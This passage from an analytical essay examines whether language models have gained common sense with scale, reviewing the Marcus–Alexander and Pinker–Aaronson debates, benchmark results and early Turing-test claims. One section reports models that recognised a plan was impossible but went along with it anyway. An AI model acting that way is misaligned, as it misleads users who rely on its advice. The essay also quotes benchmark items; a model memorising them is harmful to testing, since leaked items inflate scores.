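The complexity brake may still be real. Researchers can't yet explain in detail how a large language model arrives at most of its answers, so building these models has not brought the kind of understanding that Allen and Greaves thought had to come first. That understanding may be as hard to get as they argued, even though it probably wasn't needed to build the models.

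Allen's example of common sense was the inference that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A reader quoted in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that once a machine could make that inference, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off". Language models now make such inferences easily, but people still disagree about how far off human-level AI is, so both optimists and sceptics have overestimated what a single example of common sense would prove.

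### What blunders show

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis based their case on the mistakes that language models make about everyday life. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted Scott Alexander's observation that the models keep getting better. In passages quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but said this was because it had learned from more word sequences. He saw no reason to think this had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world".

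A person who reads that somebody has poured juice into a glass keeps track of the glass, the liquid and the drinker, and can answer questions about them that nobody has ever asked. A machine that has learned only which words tend to follow which needs to have been trained on something similar to answer them. If language models work this way, training on more text will make errors rarer on familiar questions but will not eliminate them on unfamiliar ones. Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and wrote that despite its huge data sets, the knowledge it had gained was "superficial and unreliable".

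Alexander replied, also on Astral Codex Ten, that each model corrects its predecessor's mistakes. He also imagined a perfect test containing every reasoning problem a person could be asked. If GPT-2 got 20 per cent right and GPT-3 got 40 per cent, he saw no reason a later model could not get 100 per cent, since Marcus could not name a kind of problem that such models would never solve.

Alexander also doubted that people have tidy models of the world. The Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears were there, the man said that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander took such answers as a sign that people build abstract reasoning out of simpler pattern matching, given enough education and concentration.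 But the man may have declined to trust a stranger's premise, which would be sensible and would suggest that he had a model of the world that gave little weight to hearsay.

Marcus did name one kind of failure. In April 2022, in tweets preserved on the archive page *Gary Marcus*, he pointed to compositionality, the ability to combine the meanings of parts into the meaning of a whole. He was discussing an image generator that could not reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube as described. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he wrote, and there would be no general AI without it. Vitor, one of Alexander's readers, thought that fixing the image generators' problem might require solving AI as a whole, and Astral Codex Ten records that Alexander agreed to bet against him. Image generators have since become much better at such requests, but compositionality is a broad term, and a critic can always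 describe a more complicated scene.

### Has Marcus made a testable prediction?

Marcus has made several predictions, but most of them don't distinguish his view from Alexander's. The clearest was his offer to bet on finding mistakes in GPT-4 within a day. Anyone could have checked this, but Alexander expected the same result.

The two men disagreed about how quickly the mistakes would become rare, and a collection of mistakes can't show that. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their questions for GPT-3 were not a representative sample. They had made the questions difficult on purpose and left out those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly.

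In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus predicted that scaling would not lead to general AI. He later told Communications of the ACM that his prediction was proving correct, because adding data was not solving the core problems and companies with big training runs were not getting the results they expected. But scaling laws also predict diminishing returns, so only a slowdown greater than they predict, or a kind of error that stops becoming rarer, would support his view.

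Marcus's most general prediction is that AI needs a new paradigm, but he makes it more modestly than his opponents sometimes suggest. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so". Alexander, in *Open Thread 228*, recorded Marcus's complaint that he had been misrepresented as saying GPT's failures proved the approach was doomed, when he considered them only evidence for that.

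Alexander's forecasts make this dispute testable. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 90 per cent chance that the first widely accepted general AI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66 per cent chance that it would do so without any shift towards the hand-built symbolic reasoning that Marcus favours. This leaves a 24 per cent chance that deep learning would succeed with such a shift. People could check this by examining how the system works, although they would first have to agree that it was a general AI.

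By late 2024 both camps could claim some support. *AI #90*, a newsletter of the time, guessed that the old way of scaling, by itself, was hitting a wall, but that progress remained rapid because companies had found other methods, starting with o1. A forum post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argued that reasoning models did much better on the kinds of task Marcus had used to criticise AI because they could check their work, and that they were still language models with extra reinforcement learning. Whether this makes Marcus right depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as a new paradigm, and he had not said in advance what would count.

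A better test would compare a model's scores on newly invented questions with its scores on equally hard questions that resemble published text. If the model doesn't understand the world that the text describes, it should do far worse on the new questions, and the gap should remain as models grow. If the gap instead shrinks towards the one found when people take the same test, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's explanation, even if he can still find mistakes.

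The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't show a lack of general intelligence. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a system because of one blunder, but in a Turing test, a mistake no person would make still gives the system away, however intelligent it is.

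### Pinker and Aaronson on what is being scaled

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker separated the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models is a good way to build better AI. He noted that the answers can differ, since an aeroplane works differently from a bird and can still outdo it.

His best evidence concerned how people learn. By his figures, GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, perhaps 225 billion words, which roughly halves his figure, but his point still holds. Children also need people around them. Hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up speech from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text with no social setting. The output of a half-trained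 GPT also doesn't resemble baby talk.

This is strong evidence against GPT-3 as a theory of the human mind, but a judge in a Turing test doesn't assess how a candidate learned to talk. The evidence still matters to the forecast because, if a machine needs many more examples than a child does, it will be worst at whatever people rarely write about, which is the knowledge Kapor expected a judge to look for.

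Pinker also argued that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, while GPT-3 only continues text and can't do either. He wrote that this was why nobody used it to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except as a stunt. People now use language models for all three, so this evidence no longer supports his argument. He also overlooks Gwern's point that understanding helps prediction, which applies to intentions too. For example, a story is much easier to continue if one knows that a character is lying to get a job.

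Pinker's broadest objection was that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, which implies as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets". Turing had avoided defining intelligence by asking whether a machine could fool an observer, but Pinker thought the next 70 years had mostly shown how easily observers are fooled.

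The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, with a reply. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) thought the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Both accepted that GPT-3 was astonishing, that it had refuted confident predictions, and that it failed to model the world as people do. They differed over which of these points to emphasise.

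Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence either. He instead gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself were added, people would soon have little left to do except understand and use the results.

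If thinking is a kind of computation, a program could in principle do this by simulating each brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI that way. He argued that "superintelligence" describes at least one possible thing, so whether anyone can build it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

Pinker answered that AI was not heading in that direction and that a faster Einstein would still be ordinary outside physics. He added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take as long as before. Aaronson pointed out that his imaginary program already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among theories before he sped it up, which answers the objection about search. He had chosen a copy of a real person to avoid assuming an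 ability that might be impossible. Pinker's point about experiments holds, but Aaronson had already allowed for it by having his Einstein wait for human physicists to report back.

Aaronson was much less certain about the engineering. He said nobody knew the answer, and that one could consistently believe AI had come only 0.00001 per cent of the way. But he expected people to know vastly more by 2030, including whether larger models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises and avoid contradicting themselves. These abilities are worth watching because a hostile judge in a Turing test would test all of them. He also noticed that the probabilities Marcus and Alexander gave were closer together than their rhetoric suggested.

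Aaronson explained the difference in tone by recalling the start of the COVID pandemic. In February 2020, serious people felt they had to explain why a naive extrapolation of the case numbers must be wrong, and in March they saw that it had been right. He conceded that the February attitude is often the better one, since many outbreaks die out, and placed himself at about 26 February on that timeline.

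Pinker thought the comparison misleading because it treats intelligence as a substance that comes in larger or smaller amounts. Epidemiologists can count infected people, but forecasters of the Turing test have no similar count of how human a machine seems over two hours, even though they can count parameters or measure the loss. This makes Pinker's objection serious for anyone who wants to predict a date from a trend.

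If observers are as gullible as Pinker suggests, a machine may pass the test before its abilities justify it. Someone could therefore agree with Pinker completely and still bet on Kurzweil's prediction, as long as the judges were ordinary people.

### More reliable without being smarter

The blogger Nostalgebraist accepted most of the optimists' premises but doubted that any affordable increase in size would make a model noticeably smarter. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he agreed that the loss would keep falling with more compute and data, perhaps all the way to its floor, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But he thought scaling "de-noises" the abilities that small models already have, making them more dependable without adding new kinds.

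He based this partly on how training works. The loss penalises bad predictions much more than mediocre ones. Raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 per cent cuts the loss on that token by 0.69, but raising it from 50 to 51 per cent cuts it by only 0.02. A growing model therefore improves first on its weakest subjects and becomes passable at nearly everything early on. After that it should improve gradually, with few sudden gains in understanding.

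He also had some evidence. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a language model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are also better at inferring the task from the prompt, which may account for part of a rise in scores. That weakens forecasts that extend those scores to human level.

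An OpenAI chart had suggested that models with 100 million parameters think every president was George Washington, while those with 3 billion understand the order. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models the presidents as a plain list with dates. Even when the smaller models' first guess was wrong, the right name was often among their top ten guesses.

He also had tens of thousands of samples to draw on, because he ran a bot that wrote posts with these models. Larger models made sense for longer, but he thought their failures were just as bad. In one GPT-3 sample, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film turns into an invented plot. Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, who later turns up in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a film review followed by the word "Advertisements". He argued that most samples are dull and plausible and a few are hopeless, so even if people can identify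 machine text only 52 per cent of the time, that doesn't mean every sample is nearly perfect.

Nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of the draft when he published it in November 2021. He had written it without knowing of BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests whose preliminary results included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The writer janus replied that a steady gain in reliability can look like a new ability. If a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it, a model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy per token, it will succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent, in 90 per cent. Nostalgebraist had not considered this before and thought it might explain why models' arithmetic had improved so suddenly, but he noted that the explanation only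 applies when the error rate passes through the right range.

The same arithmetic applies to the bet. If a candidate writes 3,000 tokens in a two-hour interview and one senseless remark gives it away, these are its chances of getting through:

| Senseless remarks | Chance of none in 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 tokens | 5 per cent |
| 1 per 10,000 tokens | 74 per cent |
| 1 per 100,000 tokens | 97 per cent |

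The real odds of passing would be worse if the judge knew how to provoke such remarks. Still, a tenfold gain in reliability would turn an almost certain failure into a likely success without any new kind of ability. So a scaled-up model could pass even if nostalgebraist is right about what scaling does.

### What would survive a pass

If a machine passed under the bet's rules before the end of 2029, with judges as determined as Kapor wanted, nobody could still maintain that machines can't converse like people. Kapor's argument from tacit knowledge would fail as an argument about the test, because the judges would have looked for a gap in the machine's tacit knowledge and not found one. His points about feeling and awareness would be unaffected, since Kurzweil had already set consciousness aside as something the test doesn't measure. If the three judges were easy-going, a pass would damage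 Kapor's case much less.

Even if a machine passed the Turing test, that might not settle whether scaling alone is enough. A pass by a larger model trained only on more text would show that it is. But laboratories were already adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning by 2024, and few would now enter a plain text predictor. Marcus could call those additions the new paradigm he had asked for, while Alexander could point out that the system still descended from GPT-3. A pass would show that Allen and Greaves were wrong to think good software requires an understanding of the mind, though the mind might be as hard to understand as they said. It would barely affect Pinker's position, because he never thought that fooling observers proved much.

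Even if a machine passes in 2029, it could still be true that nobody can predict the date, since one correct forecast may be luck. But this claim is awkward for a sceptic to rely on, because someone who can't tell when a machine will pass has no grounds for ruling out 2029. Allen and Greaves went further when they wrote that the singularity was not near, so they needed evidence about the pace of progress just as Kurzweil did. Aaronson was more careful in an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He allowed that superintelligent AI might exist within a century but doubted that it was as likely as many people supposed. Kapor called it impossible to foresee when, or even if, a machine would succeed, yet he bet against 2029. The two are consistent if he thought a pass could come at any time over a very long period, most of it after the deadline, but then his bet depended more on how long he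 took that period to be than on anything he knew about machines.

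## Whether common sense has come with scale

In 2020, forecasters asked what a language model could do with a thousand times more parameters or training compute. Developers have since increased compute by more than that, but parameters by far less. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion, six times as many. Training compute has grown about 1,600-fold, from 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

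OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their best models, so some may be larger than Mistral's, but no company has announced a model with anything near 175 trillion parameters. Parameter counts also mean less than they did in 2020, because most of the largest models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, less than a fifth of what GPT-3 uses. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern expected the size of standard models to peak with Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, and thought the much higher counts of mixtures of experts impressed only people who didn't understand them.

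The forecasts based on parameters remain untested, and those based on compute have been tested only while several other things changed too. For example, Gwern had asked what a thousandfold increase would do for a model that only predicts text, but xAI spent a large part of Grok 4's compute on reinforcement learning.

### Asking the old questions again

The longest-running comparison uses questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote to expose the weaknesses of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Scott Alexander reran 15 of them in 2022, a newer version of GPT-3 got most of them right.

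The clearest improvement was in arithmetic. GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five, and counted 24 cookies on four plates with one cookie each. The newer model correctly answered three and four. Other answers were harder to judge. GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus counted as a mistake because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. The newer model also chose Spanish. Alexander defends the answer on Astral Codex Ten because Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he asked for the first language of somebody from Trenton, the model answered English. It also lost track of some keys left in a pub until he rephrased the problem as a plain question.

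Some of the early failures therefore occurred because testers gave a text predictor an unfinished sentence and graded its continuation as if it were answering a question. A judge in a Turing test asks questions, so the reworded versions better indicate how a model would do in one.

Nobody seems to have published a count for current models on the same 15 questions. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a sceptic, apparently Marcus, wrote that his main claim in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models inventing facts. He said this still seemed true. A reader replied that models now handle his GPT-2 reasoning examples "perfectly well".

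Alexander's bet with his reader Vitor has a clearer record, although it concerned images. They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven, perched on a woman's shoulder, holds a key in its mouth. A model had ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, some model got every detail right at least once on three of the five. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results:

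| Date | Model | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander's own marking) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, but raters from the data-labelling company Surge AI judged that Imagen had succeeded on only one of the three prompts he had counted. Gwern, whom the two bettors had chosen to settle disputes, agreed in June 2025 that Alexander had won.

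Alexander correctly predicted that the mistakes would go away, but he was less accurate about how. He had expected the problems to disappear within months, and in 2022 his rough guess was that a DALL-E 3 "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve them all. DALL-E 3 solved two of the five. The model that got all five right had a different design, in which the language model draws the picture itself instead of passing a description to a separate image generator. The bet is therefore poor evidence for the claim in his original post's title that size would fix the mistakes.

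In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He then asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that 4o couldn't draw, involving a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

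These new prompts were harder as well as unfamiliar, so we can't tell whether difficulty or unfamiliarity caused the failures. Marcus also gave some evidence against his own suspicion that the prompts in the bet had leaked. He reported that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that was not in the bet but was about as complicated as those that were.

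### The standard tests and their faults

Researchers have also measured common sense with fixed sets of questions. The best known are Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the candidate must identify what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and the three researchers expected that a machine would need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to answer correctly.

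People get more than 90 per cent of Winograd schemas right. GPT-3 got between 88 and 90 per cent in 2020, but Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 schemas in its training text. They estimated that this had raised the score by only two or three percentage points. In 2022 Davis and Marcus co-wrote a review which accepted that language models had defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge, but not that they had acquired common sense.

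WinoGrande, from 2019, is a much larger set of about 44,000 similar problems. In a typical one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the candidate must say which of them has less time to get ready for school. The researchers used a program to remove problems that a model could solve from word associations alone.

HellaSwag, also from 2019, presents a short scene with four possible endings. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, while in a wrong one she climbs into a bathtub with the dog. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled the systems of the time.

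| Test | Guessing | Best model at release | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79% | 78% | 87.5% | 94% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47% | 79% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

By 2023, a model had nearly matched people on HellaSwag, a test that had looked very hard four years earlier. But a high score on it is weak evidence of common sense. Surge AI found errors in 36 per cent of the items it checked, including ungrammatical text and wrong endings that made as much sense as the right one. Chizhov and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they replaced the scene with meaningless filler text, models still chose the same ending more than 65 per cent of the time. A model that can choose without reading the scene may be picking whichever ending is better written.

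### Everyday questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are designed to catch models that answer by association. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. In one public example, somebody drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over three minutes. The realistic answer is that no whole cubes remain, but the numbers in the question can prompt a calculation instead. Random guessing among the six options would score about 17 per cent.

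In SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, people averaged 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 17.8 per cent, no better than guessing. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the models with 76.4 per cent. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 81.9 per cent, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

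Models may since have passed the human average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's page, reports a leaderboard from 8 September with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6, but says it could not recheck the original. Even if these scores are right, the comparison is uncertain, because the human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and chance alone could move it by about five points either way. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* says the questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time, so a model that matches the human average does so on a test designed to favour people.

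In February 2026 a much simpler question spread on social media: should somebody who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model once, and 42 recommended walking. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

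Some of the written reasons were odder than the answers. One response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the car might need to be driven into the wash, but still recommended walking. One from Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, but only on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells access to these models and had an interest in showing that they need help. But his test included a human comparison, which most lists of models' mistakes lack. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the two answers, only 71.5 per cent chose "drive".

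Because people also get the question wrong, it is of limited use to a judge. The models recommended walking in 80 per cent of the repeated runs and people did so in 28.5 per cent of their answers, so an answer of "walk" raises the odds that a candidate is a machine by a factor of only 2.8. If the machine is one of the five that always answer correctly, "drive" is slightly more typical of the machine than of a person. A human foil in a real test would probably think harder than someone answering an online survey, which would make the question more useful for detecting weak models.

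### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also give the right answer without having thought about the car. If it treats driving as the safe choice, it will pass the car-wash question and then recommend driving 50 metres to buy a gift card. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by writing each question in two versions. In one version, a hidden constraint rules out the obvious choice. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. They then measured

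selectivity = P(cautious choice, with the constraint) − P(cautious choice, without it)

A model that always makes the right choice scores 1 for selectivity, and a model that ignores the constraint scores 0, however cautious it is. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 because it made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

On 100 such pairs, the human raters' selectivity was 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, and the other nine models scored lower, down to 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues call the human figure optimistic because they used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. The models did worst on questions where some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47 per cent of its attempts at these.

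Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven models with public weights gave to "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Anyone who understood the purpose of the trip would drive at every distance. The models' preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, but shifted towards driving. The six models that got the question wrong began to favour driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh got it right because it only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

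This is the best evidence here for Marcus's view that such answers come from associations between words, although it covers only three scenarios and fairly small models. People may also combine cues in this way when they answer quickly, since more than a quarter of those asked said the driver should walk.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a harsher test from 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Numbers and practical details make each request look like an ordinary planning problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases, while eight of the 12 models avoided it in fewer than 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests and selected those that made a strong model fail, so these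 rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge. They took replies from four models that mentioned the problem but carried on with the plan anyway, and asked again, either pointing out the trap or asking about the underlying fact by itself. Every model then gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This fits Gwern's slogan that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", since the first answers had made the models look more ignorant than they were. But a judge in a Turing test sees only the answer to the question asked, so knowledge that a machine fails to use won't help it.

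### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released by the nonprofit ARC Prize in March 2026, tests learning without relying on everyday knowledge. A candidate plays a series of small games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on whether the candidate finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. People could solve every game, while the best model at release scored 0.5 per cent.

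Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI gives the higher figure in its announcement and reports that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

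The lower score is better for comparing models, because every model runs in the same standard harness. The higher score fairly measures what a complete system can do, and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet is open to complete systems.

These results bear on the sceptics' claim that models fail on tasks unlike their training data. In 2025 Marcus cited poor scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, as evidence that models still struggled with compositionality. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model had worked out how one of the new games functions, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that a machine might solve the games but need far more exploration than a person. The models' efficiency is hard to explain as matching word sequences. But success at a small game with fixed rules is weak evidence that a machine can tell when a guest wants to go home, so Astra's score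 doesn't measure the kind of common sense a judge would look for.

The table gives the best results from 2025 and 2026 beside the human ones.

| Test | Best model | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 83.7% | November 2025 |
| SimpleBench, as reported by Tabbit | 86.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 83.7% | September 2026 |
| Car-wash question | 10 out of 10 (five models) | 71.5% | February 2026 |
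| Paired questions, selectivity | 0.876 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 0.867 | July 2026 |
| Impossible requests | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) | – | July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% | September 2026 |

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested Astra or the latest Claude models, so their results may already understate what the best systems can do.

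### What made the models better

Since size, data and training methods usually change together, the most useful comparisons are between closely related models. The SimpleBench leaderboard contains several:

| Comparison | Scores | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B | 19.9% and 23.0% | Nearly six times the parameters |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 18.9% and 30.9% | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
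| DeepSeek R1 and its May 2025 update | 30.9% and 40.8% | Further training |
| OpenAI's o1 at medium and high effort | 36.7% and 40.1% | More reasoning before answering |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with "thinking" | 44.9% and 46.4% | More reasoning before answering |

The DeepSeek models provide the clearest evidence because they all have 671 billion parameters, so the rise in their scores from near guessing to 40.8 per cent came from changes in training. The Llama comparison probably understates the effect of size, because the smaller model is newer and was better trained. Reasoning for longer added only a few points, but SimpleBench already prompts every model to work step by step, so even the lower scores reflect some reasoning.

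Training compute may still matter. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI built without special training in reasoning, scored 34.5 per cent, about twice GPT-4o's score. But OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models, and the earlier o1-preview had scored 41.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues found that their seven open models did not improve steadily with size on the car-wash question. They also tested four stronger models, each with three prompts meant to encourage careful reasoning. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. Telling the models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013.

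Other experiments with prompts look more encouraging. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered correctly without instructions, but did so 85 per cent of the time when a prompt made it describe the situation and the task before choosing. Telling it the car's model and where it was parked raised the score only to 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a plan is feasible helped a great deal.

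However, Jo used only a question where driving is the right answer, and Wu and colleagues used only requests that can't work. A prompt that made a model more likely to find a problem with any request would look like an improvement on both tests. One of Li and colleagues' prompts made DeepSeek R1 far more likely to infer constraints that weren't there, while barely changing its accuracy when a constraint did apply.

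The gains can also be fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same reasoning prompt alone. When the prompt was inside a longer set of instructions, of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in six of 20 trials with one set and in none with another. A machine in a Turing test would have a long persona prompt, and the instructions that make it sound human might also make it worse at noticing where the car is, though nobody has tested this.

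Training on human feedback might explain why models go along with plans they have identified as unworkable, since raters tend to reward helpful answers. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but complied anyway in 44 per cent of Wu and colleagues' requests. They report that it complied 86 per cent of the time after identifying the problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it identified the problem and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 60 per cent. The explanation is still a guess, because no experiment here compares a model before and after training on human feedback.

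Leaked questions account for some of the progress, but probably not most of it. Brown and colleagues estimated that leaks had little effect on the Winograd schema results, and Alexander got the same results with similar questions as with the originals. Leaks are a greater worry for famous puzzles. The car-wash question had been public for five months when Li and colleagues ran their tests in July, and they warn that this may have inflated scores on the versions with a constraint.

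### How the predictions have fared

Paul Barba expected models to reach human-level benchmark scores at 15 to 20 trillion parameters. In 2023, GPT-4 scored within a fraction of a percentage point of humans on HellaSwag, but its successors still recommended walking to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed. His method probably overestimated both the model size needed to match human scores and how much common sense those scores would indicate.

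Kapor thought a judge would catch a machine through gaps in its information, but the errors of 2026 mostly look different. Every model can describe what a car wash does, and the four that Wu and colleagues questioned again could usually explain why the plan was impossible. Most of the knowledge that Kapor expected books to lack seems to have been in the text or to follow from it. But he was right that a judge could expose a machine with a question a child might answer, and that was still true of most models in early 2026.

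Marcus has been right that simple failures would stay easy to find, and he predicts they still will be at the end of 2027. The evidence fits his explanation, that models lack any usable picture of the world, less well. It implies that the gap between models and people on newly written questions should have stayed wide, but on Li and colleagues' pairs, one model reached the human score and three others came within 0.06 of it. He could reply that all these systems have had training well beyond text prediction, and that he only claimed scaling text alone would fail. The DeepSeek scores support that narrower claim, since much of the improvement came without any increase in model size.

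Alexander forecast that language models would almost stop making embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030, and that forecast is still open. Whether it has already come true depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best selectivity of ten models, slightly above the human raters, but came tenth out of 12 on Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, avoiding only 14 per cent of the traps. GPT-5.4 came ninth out of ten for selectivity but fourth on the impossible requests. The two rankings should be much more alike if common sense were a single ability that grew with scale.

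## What Turing tests on language models have shown

In a Turing test, unlike a common-sense benchmark with preset questions, the judge chooses what to ask and can follow up on a strange answer. Researchers have run such tests on language models with hundreds of volunteers, and the results conflict. In one experiment judges took the machine for the human almost three times out of four, while in another only one judge in 37 did.

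### An early claim that Kurzweil rejected

The University of Reading announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old, had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 per cent of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers took their pass mark from Turing's forecast, which implied that judges would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark.

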